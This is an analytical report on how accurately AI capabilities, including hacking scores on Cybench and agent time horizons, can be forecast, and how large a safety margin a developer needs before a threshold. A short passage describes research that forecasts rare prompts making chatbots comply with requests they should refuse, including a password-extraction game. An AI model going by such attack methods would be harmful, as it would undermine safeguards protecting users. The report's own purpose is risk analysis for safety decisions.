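Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace part of the difficulty to the way testers score multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-choice question a probability of 40 percent. It gets the question right if it splits the other 60 percent evenly among the three wrong answers, but wrong if it puts all 60 percent on one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the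 wrong answers as well as that of the right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this reduces predictability, using ARC Challenge as their main example. The probability of the right answer closely tracked compute on about 90 percent of the questions. Once they compared it with the probabilities of the wrong answer choices, the share dropped to 40 percent. Marking each answer as right or wrong reduced it further. These effects don't average out over a large test, because a shift in probability from one wrong answer to another can change a score without any opposite shift to cancel it.

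A developer can avoid this problem by forecasting the probability of the right answer, or by using tasks with no listed options. Errors caused by new training data are harder to avoid. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities, but they warn that this holds only while the training data stay the same. A developer that improves its data between models may predict the new loss correctly and still misjudge what the model can do.

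### Agents

Agents' performance is even harder to forecast, because agents often need to take many steps correctly in a row. An agent that gets each of 20 independent steps right 95 percent of the time completes the whole task about 36 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it does so about 67 percent of the time. A three-point error in forecasting per-step reliability therefore leads here to an error of about 31 points in the forecast completion rate.

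Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast the benchmark scores of the best available models. Two methods predicted a score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it into a benchmark score. That measure was either a single number summarising a model's results on many benchmarks or the model's Elo rating, which is calculated from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers.

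To test the methods, they divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. They report the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight. The best method predicted the summary score from the release date and then the benchmark score from the summary score, with an error of 8.2 percentage points. Predicting the benchmark score directly from compute gave an error of 11.9 points, and using compute to predict the Elo rating first gave 19.7.

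Release dates did better than compute, which is awkward for the optimist argument because it starts from compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release dates also capture improvements in algorithms. A developer has an advantage here because it knows its own improvements and can include them in effective compute. However, the backtests were fairly easy in some respects. They covered language-model benchmarks such as maths and science questions rather than agent tasks, and some forecasts looked only about two months ahead.

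The same researchers then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast agent scores for January 2026. This method had an error of 9.5 points in the backtests. They expected agents with strong elicitation to solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems. The best score by then was 80.9 percent, which Claude Opus 4.5 reached in November 2025, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a dated list of results from There's AI For That. That was about 6 points below the forecast. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6 percent in April 2026, about three months later than forecast.

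Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that agents with a simple set-up would score 54 percent. In February 2026, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 percent with little more than a command line, about 23 points above the forecast, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because the set-ups differed and the newer models could spend much more computation on reasoning before they answered. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast did not allow for this.

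The two results suggest that the researchers predicted the best performance fairly well but badly misjudged how much effort it would take to get it. Their forecast implied that strong elicitation would add 33 points to the score, but the best published result was only about 4 points above the result with a simple set-up. They did not expect simple set-ups to reach 90 percent until January 2028. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97 percent with Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple set-up, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

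Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions, measures something closer to a dangerous capability. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 66 percent for January 2026 with strong elicitation. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5 gives an average first-attempt success rate of 82 percent on 39 of the 40 challenges, 16 points above the forecast. On the path implied by the forecast, agents would have reached 82 percent around July 2026, so the result came about seven months early. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 60 percent, 6 points below the forecast, so a single newer model changed the forecast from an overestimate to an underestimate.

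Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would reach 90 percent on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, solved every challenge in a subset of 35, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview. If it had failed the other five, it would still have scored 87.5 percent. So agents reached 90 percent, or came within 2.5 points of it, before the interval began.

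Two benchmarks are too few to establish a typical error, but misses of −6 and +16 points are roughly in line with the 9.5-point error in the backtests. Pimpale and colleagues' intervals were wider for RE-Bench, the benchmark closest to AI research, which measures how well agents do on machine-learning engineering tasks. Their best guess for when agents would reach a score of 1, which matches human experts, was December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They had results from only eight models for RE-Bench, compared with 17 for each of the other benchmarks.

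### Precision and closeness to danger

Several causes of error recur in these cases. Changes in how models are trained can break a trend, as when developers began training them to reason at length. Benchmark noise can change a score even when the model stays the same. For example, gu-log cites work in which Anthropic shifted coding scores by 6 points just by changing the size of the test machines. Scaling trends can also reverse, as on the Hindsight Neglect task, where larger models had done worse until GPT-4 did better.

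The table starts with the quantity furthest from any danger, and its positive errors are underestimates.

| Quantity | Size of extrapolation | Error | Closeness to a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on code | 10,000x compute | Very small, in OpenAI's description | Remote: an average over text |
| GPT-4 on HumanEval, without the hardest problems | 1,000x compute | Very small for most groups of problems, negative for the easiest | Low: programming problems that small models can already solve |
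| Llama 3 on ARC Challenge | 3,800x compute | Slightly positive | Low: school science |
| 12 common benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7x compute | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 at worst | Low: general knowledge, maths and short programs |
| Six language-model benchmarks (Pimpale and colleagues) | The next group of models by release date | 8.2 points with the best method, 11.9 from compute alone (root mean square) | Low to moderate: harder reasoning and knowledge |
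| SWE-bench Verified | Up to about a year | −6 points with strong elicitation, about +23 with a simple set-up | Moderate: software work that AI research also needs |
| Cybench | Up to about a year | +16 points with strong elicitation | Fairly high: hacking, but in exercises |
| Unaided attacks on hardened systems | No forecast in these studies | Unknown | The dangerous capability itself |

Errors tend to grow towards the bottom of the table, partly because the capabilities there are closer to dangerous ones and partly because the forecasters had less information and control. OpenAI, Meta and Apple were predicting their own models and controlled how they trained them. Pimpale and colleagues were outsiders who used public data to predict the best model that any company would release. A developer with its own small training runs would probably have predicted its model's Cybench score more accurately.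 The errors for agents therefore probably overstate the error a well-prepared company would make, while Apple's 2 points probably understate it, because companies usually change their methods and data between models.

A better reason to expect forecasts to be less precise near a dangerous capability is that the most relevant tests provide very little data to extrapolate from. Anthropic treats attacks across a network of several machines as a key indicator of catastrophic risk. When it tested Opus 4.5, a Claude model solved one of these challenges without help for the first time. Anthropic still judged that the model did not have catastrophically risky hacking abilities, and it described the improvement as within expectation. But before that first success, a forecaster would have had only scores of zero to work with.

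A benchmark can go from too easy to too hard in a single revision. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's hacking benchmark but completed none of the 13 in the second from start to finish. The score on the first version has almost no room to improve, and a score of zero on the second doesn't show how close the model is to its first success. OpenAI avoided such zero scores by leaving out the coding problems that its small models could not solve.

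A developer that needs a number for the last row of the table has to use the forecast error from an easier test. The +16-point error on Cybench would exceed the 15-point margin in the earlier hacking example. A developer with better data could argue for a smaller figure, but it would have to show that its past forecasts of hacking ability, not just of loss, had been that accurate.

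## Whether forecasts tend to underestimate capability

The 16-point error on Cybench would be easy to correct if every hacking forecast were 16 points too low, because the developer could add 16 points to the next one. Adding a constant removes bias, which is an average error other than zero, but it doesn't remove upward skew, which is a longer tail of large positive errors than of large negative ones.

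Suppose a developer's last five models scored 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 points higher on a hacking test than it had forecast. Its forecasts were 10 points too low on average, and adding 10 points to each would have left no error larger than 2. A second developer's forecasts were also 10 points too low on average, but its models scored −3, 0, +1, +2 and +50 points relative to forecast. Adding 10 points to each forecast would have left four of them 8 to 13 points too high and the fifth 40 points too low.

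In the earlier example, with a forecast of 45 and a threshold of 60, both developers would raise the forecast to 55. If past errors are a guide, the first developer's model will score between 53 and 57. The second developer's will probably score between 42 and 47, but it has a one-in-five chance of scoring 95.

### Forecasts that were too low

On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year, the longest time horizon of any AI system on software tasks like METR's would be 24 hours at a 50 percent success rate. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. By early March, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she expected the year-end figure to be more than 100 hours.

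Going from 24 to 100 hours takes log₂(100/24) ≈ 2.1 doublings. If Cotra's January uncertainty was log-normal, it forms a bell curve when measured in doublings, and its 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the median. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, which is log₂(40/24) ≈ 0.74 doublings above her median of 24 hours, so one standard deviation is about 0.88 doublings. A result of 100 hours would then be about 2.35 standard deviations above her median, and a result at least that high should happen about once in 100 such forecasts.

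But the figure of 100 hours was itself a forecast. METR's tasks were too short to measure a horizon that long, and Cotra expected her colleagues to struggle to create longer ones. Later in the year Faisal, citing The Information, put recent models at about a working week. If that means a 50 percent horizon of around 40 hours, the January median was about 0.7 doublings too low, and the outcome was no higher than Cotra's own 80th percentile. The March guess would then have been more than a doubling too high, though a few weeks of the year remained.

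Even the smaller miss is uncertain, because METR's new suite also has more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in human completion times. A difference that large between the old and new suites could hide a miss of 0.7 doublings or create the appearance of one.

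The choice of unit also affects whether errors look skewed. Cotra's range extended 16 hours above her median and 9 hours below it, but in doublings it was nearly symmetrical, at 0.74 above and 0.68 below. So Lewis's objection that capability has no unit with equal steps applies to the skew of forecast errors as well as their size. Doublings are probably the better unit here, because Fithian found that on tasks longer than 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises roughly in line with doublings of task length.

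In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a wider set of predictions against 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he had joined LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
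| FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult maths problems | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel | 40 percent at the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average of every group | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026, with 6 hours on track in October |
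| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

By September, the actual FrontierMath score was already 62 points above Todd's forecast, a level he had not expected until about 2030. Outcomes fell within his stated ranges for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

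Forecasts for research mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

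None of these forecasts was about a dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) comes closer, because it concerns hacking. Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software, was about seven months ahead of that line (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

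The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on single hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in full in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. Epoch AI could not include that result in its index, so the seven months may slightly understate the jump.

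This lead applies mainly to exploits, meaning working attacks on known flaws. Epoch found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, serious flaws on record in May were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's programme also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a model to find unknown flaws as well as exploit them, so a seven-month lead in exploits alone does not put a model seven months closer to that threshold.

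Epoch also examined Mythos Preview because Anthropic had announced a leap, so its result is weak evidence about typical models. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model did not break the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. If so, the seven months are the error of a forecast based only on dates. Anthropic knew how large its model was and could have made a better forecast than an outsider who knew only the release dates of earlier models.

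### Forecasts that were too high

People who expected very fast progress have often overestimated it. AI 2027 is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI progresses from unreliable agents to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

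An error in pace grows with the length of the forecast. If a forecaster expects a time horizon to double four times in a year and progress runs at 65 percent of that pace, the horizon doubles 2.6 times, an error of −1.4 doublings. Over a three-month training run, the error would be only −0.35 doublings. The developer would correct this bias by multiplying the predicted growth by 0.65, because subtracting a fixed number of doublings would not work for runs of different lengths.

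The average also combines overestimates and underestimates. AI 2027 predicted a top score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. In a separate survey, forecasters predicted 88 percent by the end of that year, and the result was 81 percent. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above a prediction of $18 billion. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace Lifland and Kokotajlo had intended to predict, but at 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

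Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was also lower than they had forecast, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. They had misjudged the starting point, which harms a forecast as much as misjudging the growth.

AI 2027 can't offset the panel's underestimates, because it described an unusually fast path. Todd points out that its writers considered this path the single most likely one, but that their median date for advanced AI was later. AI 2027 is still useful evidence that errors depend on who makes the forecast. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months would have done well. These leaders also decide whether a run continues, though their public predictions may be more optimistic than their internal forecasts.

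The direction of the error has also changed over time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) described a case for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling, in which models would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and METR estimates its horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is about 1.8 doublings lower. Someone who relied on that case and then concluded that claims of rapid progress were exaggerated would have had a poor basis for forecasting 2026.

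### Test scores and real work

Naam argues that the best-known forecasts are far too high even now. Besides the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between extrapolated time horizons and the ones OpenAI and Google reported from their own work, he calculates ratios of 111 and 114 for the original AI 2027 scenario. He extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate for the best model on 1 September 2026. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

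Todd and Naam can both be right, because forecasts can underestimate benchmark results even when those results overstate what agents can do at work. Todd compared predicted benchmark results with actual ones and found that the actual results came earlier than predicted. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with work inside companies and found that the estimates greatly overstated what agents could do there.

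Some of Naam's gap comes from the success rate he uses. OpenAI published its internal data in *Research acceleration* (2026), and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that its agents finished 46 percent of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. So at a success rate near 50 percent, the agents' horizon on this work is hours long. But Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

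The rest of the gap probably comes from how much the work depends on judgement. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. METR had also found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people graded the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

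If a developer defines its threshold as a test score, only the error in forecasting that score matters. If the threshold describes real work, the developer also has to estimate how well a model with that score would do the work, and the way it accounts for the difference can turn an underestimate into an overestimate, or the reverse.

Suppose a developer forecasts a benchmark horizon of 10 hours, and the finished model reaches 40, so the forecast was 2 doublings too low. Suppose also that horizons on real work are one thirty-second as long, or 5 doublings shorter, which gives the model a real-work horizon of 1.25 hours (75 minutes). If the developer had treated benchmark hours as hours of real work, it would have expected 10 hours, which is 3 doublings too high. If it had adjusted for the gap measured on its previous model, it would have expected about 19 minutes, which is again 2 doublings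 too low.

A developer that has already allowed for the gap between tests and real work therefore gains extra safety only if the gap widens, because its old conversion from test results to real work then gives too high a forecast. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which suggests the gap was widening.

This is more reassuring about AI research than about hacking. An exploit either works or fails, so a computer can check it and reinforcement learning can train the skill directly. It is much harder to check whether a research direction is promising. Agents' difficulty with planning research therefore doesn't justify subtracting five doublings from a hacking forecast. Even for AI research the reassurance is limited, because METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled while agents still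 needed a lot of human direction.

### Why errors might lean upward

A curve fitted to past models reflects only the methods behind those models. Developers try new methods and drop the ones that don't help, so the changes between one model and the next are more likely to raise capability than to lower it. Most of these changes help a little and a few help a lot, which would produce upward skew as well as bias. However, a trend fitted over several years already includes the usual gains from new methods, so a forecast based on it is too low only if the new gains are larger than usual.

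AI capabilities seem to have improved faster than usual from 2024 onwards. ryan_greenblatt gives a doubling time for METR's time horizons of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But a forecaster can't simply assume a large gain from each new method. He had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might produce a very large jump, but developers had greatly scaled it up by August 2025 and the jump did not come.

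Better elicitation after a forecast also makes the forecast more likely to be too low. Forecasts usually target the best score anyone has achieved, which can only rise as people find better tools. Forecasters who anticipate this can overshoot, as Pimpale and colleagues did when they predicted 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified with strong elicitation. People can also mistake added effort for greater capability, which is why Epoch AI would not attribute the surge in recorded software flaws to Mythos Preview alone.

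Another cause is averaging a fast recent trend with a slow older one. Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in November 2025, roughly 400 days before the end of 2026. Doubling every 210 days gives about 19 hours, and doubling every 135 days gives about 39. Cotra wasn't sure whether the faster trend was real, so she chose a median of 24 hours. If the faster trend continued without accelerating further, the outcome would be about 0.7 doublings above her median, the same size as the miss implied by the working-week figure.

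Todd had placed many of his forecasts about halfway between the two trends for the same reason. This can be sensible, because someone who thinks the two trends are equally likely should put the median between them, even though the result will probably fall on one side or the other. If growth had returned to its older pace, Cotra's forecast would have been slightly too high.

Many forecasters were uncertain about the same trend at the same time, and they all underestimated it. Their errors are therefore closer to one observation than to dozens, which also reduces how much the long list of underestimates can prove.

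Todd identifies a second mistake, which is easier to fix. He had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. If a score goes from 5 to 10 percent in a year, a forecaster who adds another 5 points will predict 15, but another doubling would bring it to 20. Fitting a curve that is exponential at low scores and flattens as scores approach 100 removes this error.

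Another problem is that small samples miss rare events. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from real users would contain about a hundred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies a method for forecasting these rare failures, which Jones and colleagues introduced in 2025. Testers score how close the model comes to failure on each test prompt. They plot the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of prompts the model will receive in use.

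Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on real user prompts marked as toxic, and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They used eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and for every model, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts understated the probability of failure on the worst of 2,050 other prompts by a factor of about 60.

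Their theory explains why the error can go either way. With the error defined as actual minus forecast, it is approximately G − T − C:

- T is noise from having few test prompts, and under the usual method it tends to make the forecast too high.
- C depends on how the true curve bends away from the straight line, and it can have either sign.
- G is positive when a rare, high-risk kind of prompt is missing from the test but present in use, so it can only make the forecast too low.

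These experiments concern the worst behaviour of finished models, whereas a developer deciding whether to continue a training run wants to know the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The same problem arises in capability forecasts when a few attempts are used to estimate the result of many. METR runs each model six times on each task. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will fail all six runs 99.4 percent of the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

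### Whether a developer can correct the lean

Underestimation alone does not make it unsafe to continue a run. If a developer's forecasts were always one doubling too low, it could add one doubling to each forecast before comparing it with the threshold. This correction fails when the error varies from one forecast to the next, and the developer then has to leave enough margin below the threshold to cover that variation.

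The three agent forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues whose target dates have passed give no support for a constant correction, though three is very few and two concern the same benchmark. The errors were −6 points on SWE-bench Verified with strong elicitation, +23 on the same benchmark with a simple set-up, and +16 on Cybench, an average of +11. A forecaster has to estimate a correction from other forecasts, before knowing the error on the new one. Correcting each of these forecasts by the average error of the other two would have changed the errors to about −26, +18 and +8, and raised the root mean square error from 16.5 points to 18.5.

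Schwarzer and Niekum tested correction more thoroughly, in a game where a chatbot has to keep a password secret. They designed the game so that forecasts would usually be too low: a rare and especially effective kind of attack made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. They then adjusted the forecasts using the errors on other passwords. This reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, so the typical error was still more than 40 percent of its original size. Retraining the model to make its worst failures follow the line used for forecasting reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. The forecasters knew their forecasts were usually too low, but the errors varied too much in size for a simple correction to eliminate them.

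Forecasts in the wider record also seem to lean toward underestimating capability, but not consistently. Most panel forecasts were too low and AI 2027 was too high, while forecasts for SWE-bench and for revenue missed in opposite directions within the same document. In the largest errors in people's central forecasts, on FrontierMath and research mathematics, capability exceeded the forecast, which suggests upward skew. These errors don't establish that skew, because forecasters write about their biggest surprises and many of the errors came from the same acceleration.

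Forecasters may still be able to correct part of their tendency to underestimate. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. But Cotra titled her March post "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", so having made the mistake before was not enough to keep her from repeating it.

A developer can record its own forecasts on one test using one method, which gives it a better correction than one borrowed from public forecasters. If its errors typically vary by 10 points around their average, the average of five errors is uncertain by about 4.5 points. An average of +10 would then be good evidence of a bias, but an average of +5 could easily be chance. At one new model every three months, five errors take over a year to collect, and the trend can change in that time. For example, the doubling time of METR's horizons fell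 by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025. The developer can reasonably add the bias that its record supports to its forecasts, but it still needs margin in case the next model departs from that record.

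## Calculating the precision that a decision requires

After correcting its forecast for known bias, a developer still has to judge whether the remaining margin is large enough. That depends on how likely the model is to exceed the forecast by more than the margin, and on how much of that risk the developer will accept. The rule derived below is original to this report and not taken from any company's policy, but its parts are standard in medicine, weather forecasting and industrial measurement.

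### The tolerated crossing probability

Suppose a developer can either continue a run or pause it until stronger safeguards are ready. C is the cost of a needless pause, meaning a pause before a model that would have stayed below the threshold anyway. L is the extra loss from crossing the threshold unprepared instead of pausing in time. If the model has a probability p of crossing, the expected loss is pL from continuing and (1 − p)C from pausing. The developer should continue only if pL is the smaller of the two, which means:

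p < C/(C + L)

The right-hand side is the tolerated crossing probability, the highest chance the developer should accept of passing the threshold unprepared. It is 10 percent if L is 9 times C, and about 0.1 percent if L is 1,000 times C.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) trace the threshold to work by Pauker and Kassirer almost 50 years earlier. Nixon and colleagues write the threshold as 1/(1 + r), where r is the harm from wrongly doing nothing divided by the harm from wrongly acting, so r equals L/C. They argue that few clinicians use the threshold because it requires a number for every harm and benefit.

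They start from the probability. At a probability p, acting is worthwhile only if wrongly doing nothing would be at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as wrongly acting. In their example, a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6 percent chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics would make sense only if under-treating her were at least about 16 times as bad as over-treating her, and they judge that it is not. A developer that can't quantify the harm of a catastrophe can use the same method. With a 2 percent chance of crossing, it should continue only if an unprepared crossing would be less than 49 times as bad as a needless pause. People can debate whether the ratio is below 49 without first agreeing on a value for L.

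Weather forecasters use a slightly different limit. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, recommend taking precautions when p exceeds C/L, because a governor who evacuates a city pays for the evacuation whether or not the hurricane comes. In Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf*, the villagers likewise lose C in working time whenever they run to help, and L if they stay where they are and there is a wolf. The two limits differ because L here is the whole loss, not the extra loss compared with acting in time. The difference hardly matters for catastrophes, since both limits are about 0.1 percent when L is 1,000 times C. When L is 3 times C, the forecasters' limit is 33 percent and the other is 25 percent.

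L is the average loss across everything that might follow a crossing. If one crossing in 50 led to a disaster 50,000 times as bad as a needless pause, and the other 49 did no harm, L would be 1,000 times C. L also includes only the loss that pausing would prevent. If nine tenths of that danger would remain after the pause, L would fall to 100 times C and the tolerated probability would rise to about 1 percent. C includes more than lost time, because staff may stop taking warnings seriously after several needless pauses.

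### From a probability to a margin

Call the margin m, the bias b and the standard deviation of the errors s. The model crosses the threshold when the forecast error is larger than m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the developer can keep the chance of crossing within its limit by requiring:

m − b ≥ z × s

The multiplier z depends only on the tolerated probability. JCGM (2012), a guide from the international committee that sets out how to evaluate measurements, lists it as 1.28 for 10 percent, 1.64 for 5 percent, 2.33 for 1 percent and 3.09 for 0.1 percent. Rearranging the formula gives the precision that a decision requires:

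s ≤ (m − b)/z

The developer in the earlier hacking example had a threshold of 60 and a forecast of 45, which left a margin of 15 points. If its forecasts are unbiased, s can be at most 6.4 points to keep the chance of crossing the threshold to 1 percent, and at most 4.9 points to keep it to 0.1 percent. If its forecasts are 5 points too low on average, the margin shrinks to 10 points and the limits fall to 4.3 and 3.2 points.

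A guard band, in measurement engineering, is the distance between the legal limit and the stricter limit that engineers apply to their readings. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written by the global association for laboratory accreditation, describe it as a safety factor. Without one, an inspector who accepts a part that measures exactly at the limit has a 50 percent chance of being wrong. According to JCGM, one international standard for manufactured parts sets the guard band at two standard deviations by default, which limits the chance of accepting a bad part to 2.3 percent. But inspectors then reject more good parts, just as a developer with a wider margin pauses more often when it doesn't need to.

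Anti-doping laboratories put the guard band on the other side. They report a violation only when a measurement exceeds the permitted level by more than 1.645 standard deviations, because they consider it worse to accuse an innocent athlete than to miss a guilty one. A developer that continues whenever its forecast is below the threshold has no guard band. It accepts up to a 50 percent chance of crossing, and so treats a needless pause and an unprepared crossing as equally bad.

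The standard deviation s has to cover more than the forecast itself. The developer may also be wrong about what its current model can do and about where danger begins. If these errors are independent, their squares add:

s = √(s_forecast² + s_current² + s_threshold²)

The largest error dominates this sum. With 8 points of forecast error, 4 of error in measuring the current model and 5 of uncertainty about the threshold, s is about 10.2. Halving the measurement error reduces s to 9.6, while halving the forecast error reduces it to 7.5. A developer should therefore reduce its largest source of error first, which may well be uncertainty about the threshold if the threshold is written in words.

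Assuming that the errors are independent may understate the total error. Weak elicitation, for example, can make a developer underestimate both its current model's capability and the gain from the next round of training. If the errors always moved together, they would add up in full, to 17 points in this case. But a developer that measures its forecast error by comparing old forecasts with later test scores has already counted the noise in those scores, so it should add only the errors that this comparison leaves out.

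### A margin in benchmark points

The best method that Pimpale and colleagues tested for forecasting language-model benchmarks had a typical error of 8.2 points. If we use that error as s and assume no bias, the forecast must be about 19 points below the threshold for a 1 percent chance of crossing it, and about 25 points below for a 0.1 percent chance. With a threshold of 60, the developer could continue only if it forecast a score below about 41 for the 1 percent limit, or about 35 for the 0.1 percent limit.

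A forecast of 45 fails both tests. Its 15-point margin is 1.83 standard deviations, which leaves a 3.4 percent chance of crossing the threshold. By the shortcut from medicine, the developer would be right to continue only if an unprepared crossing were less than about 29 times as bad as a needless pause. That might be true if the threshold marks moderately harmful misuse, but it is very unlikely if the threshold marks unaided attacks on hardened systems.

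A margin of 15 points would be ample if the developer forecasts as well as Apple did. Apple's average absolute error was 2.0 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 points if the errors are normally distributed. The developer would then need a margin of only 7.7 points for a 0.1 percent chance of crossing the threshold. Two competent teams could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same forecast and threshold if only one had a record like Apple's. But a developer cannot assume that its forecasts for a hacking test would be as accurate as Apple's.

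A 25-point margin is also large compared with the gains between models. On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 22 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that keeps this margin may therefore have to prepare its safeguards more than one model before it expects to need them. The bell curve also fits poorly near 0 or 100 percent, because a score of 95 can't rise by 20 points. In those ranges, the developer should measure the margin on a scale without a ceiling, such as the log-odds of success or a time horizon.

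### A margin in time horizons

Cotra's January 2026 forecast had a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, and her stated range implies a standard deviation of about 0.88 doublings. Suppose, for illustration, that the capability threshold is 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time human work. No developer is known to use that figure. The threshold is log₂(160/24), or about 2.74, doublings above the median, which is 3.1 standard deviations. If the forecast errors are normally distributed and unbiased, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 0.09 percent, just within a tolerance of 0.1 percent.

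This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If such forecasts are one doubling too low on average, the margin shrinks to 1.74 doublings and the chance of crossing rises to about 2.4 percent. The shape of the error distribution matters almost as much. If the errors follow Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve but makes very large misses more common, the chance of crossing is about 1.8 percent even without that bias. This figure assumes 4 degrees of freedom, which gives fairly heavy tails, and the same scale of 0.88 doublings.

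| Assumption about the errors | Chance of passing 160 hours | Lowest threshold with a chance of 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, no bias | 0.09 percent | About 160 hours |
| Normal, forecasts one doubling low | 2.4 percent | About 320 hours |
| Heavy-tailed, no bias | 1.8 percent | About 1,900 hours |
| Heavy-tailed, forecasts one doubling low | 6.0 percent | About 3,800 hours |

With heavy tails, a developer that insists on a risk of 0.1 percent needs the threshold to be at about 1,900 hours, close to a full working year. Cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes a third more margin under the bell curve, but nearly double the margin under the heavy-tailed curve. The t distribution used here is symmetrical, so errors with an upward skew could require even more margin.

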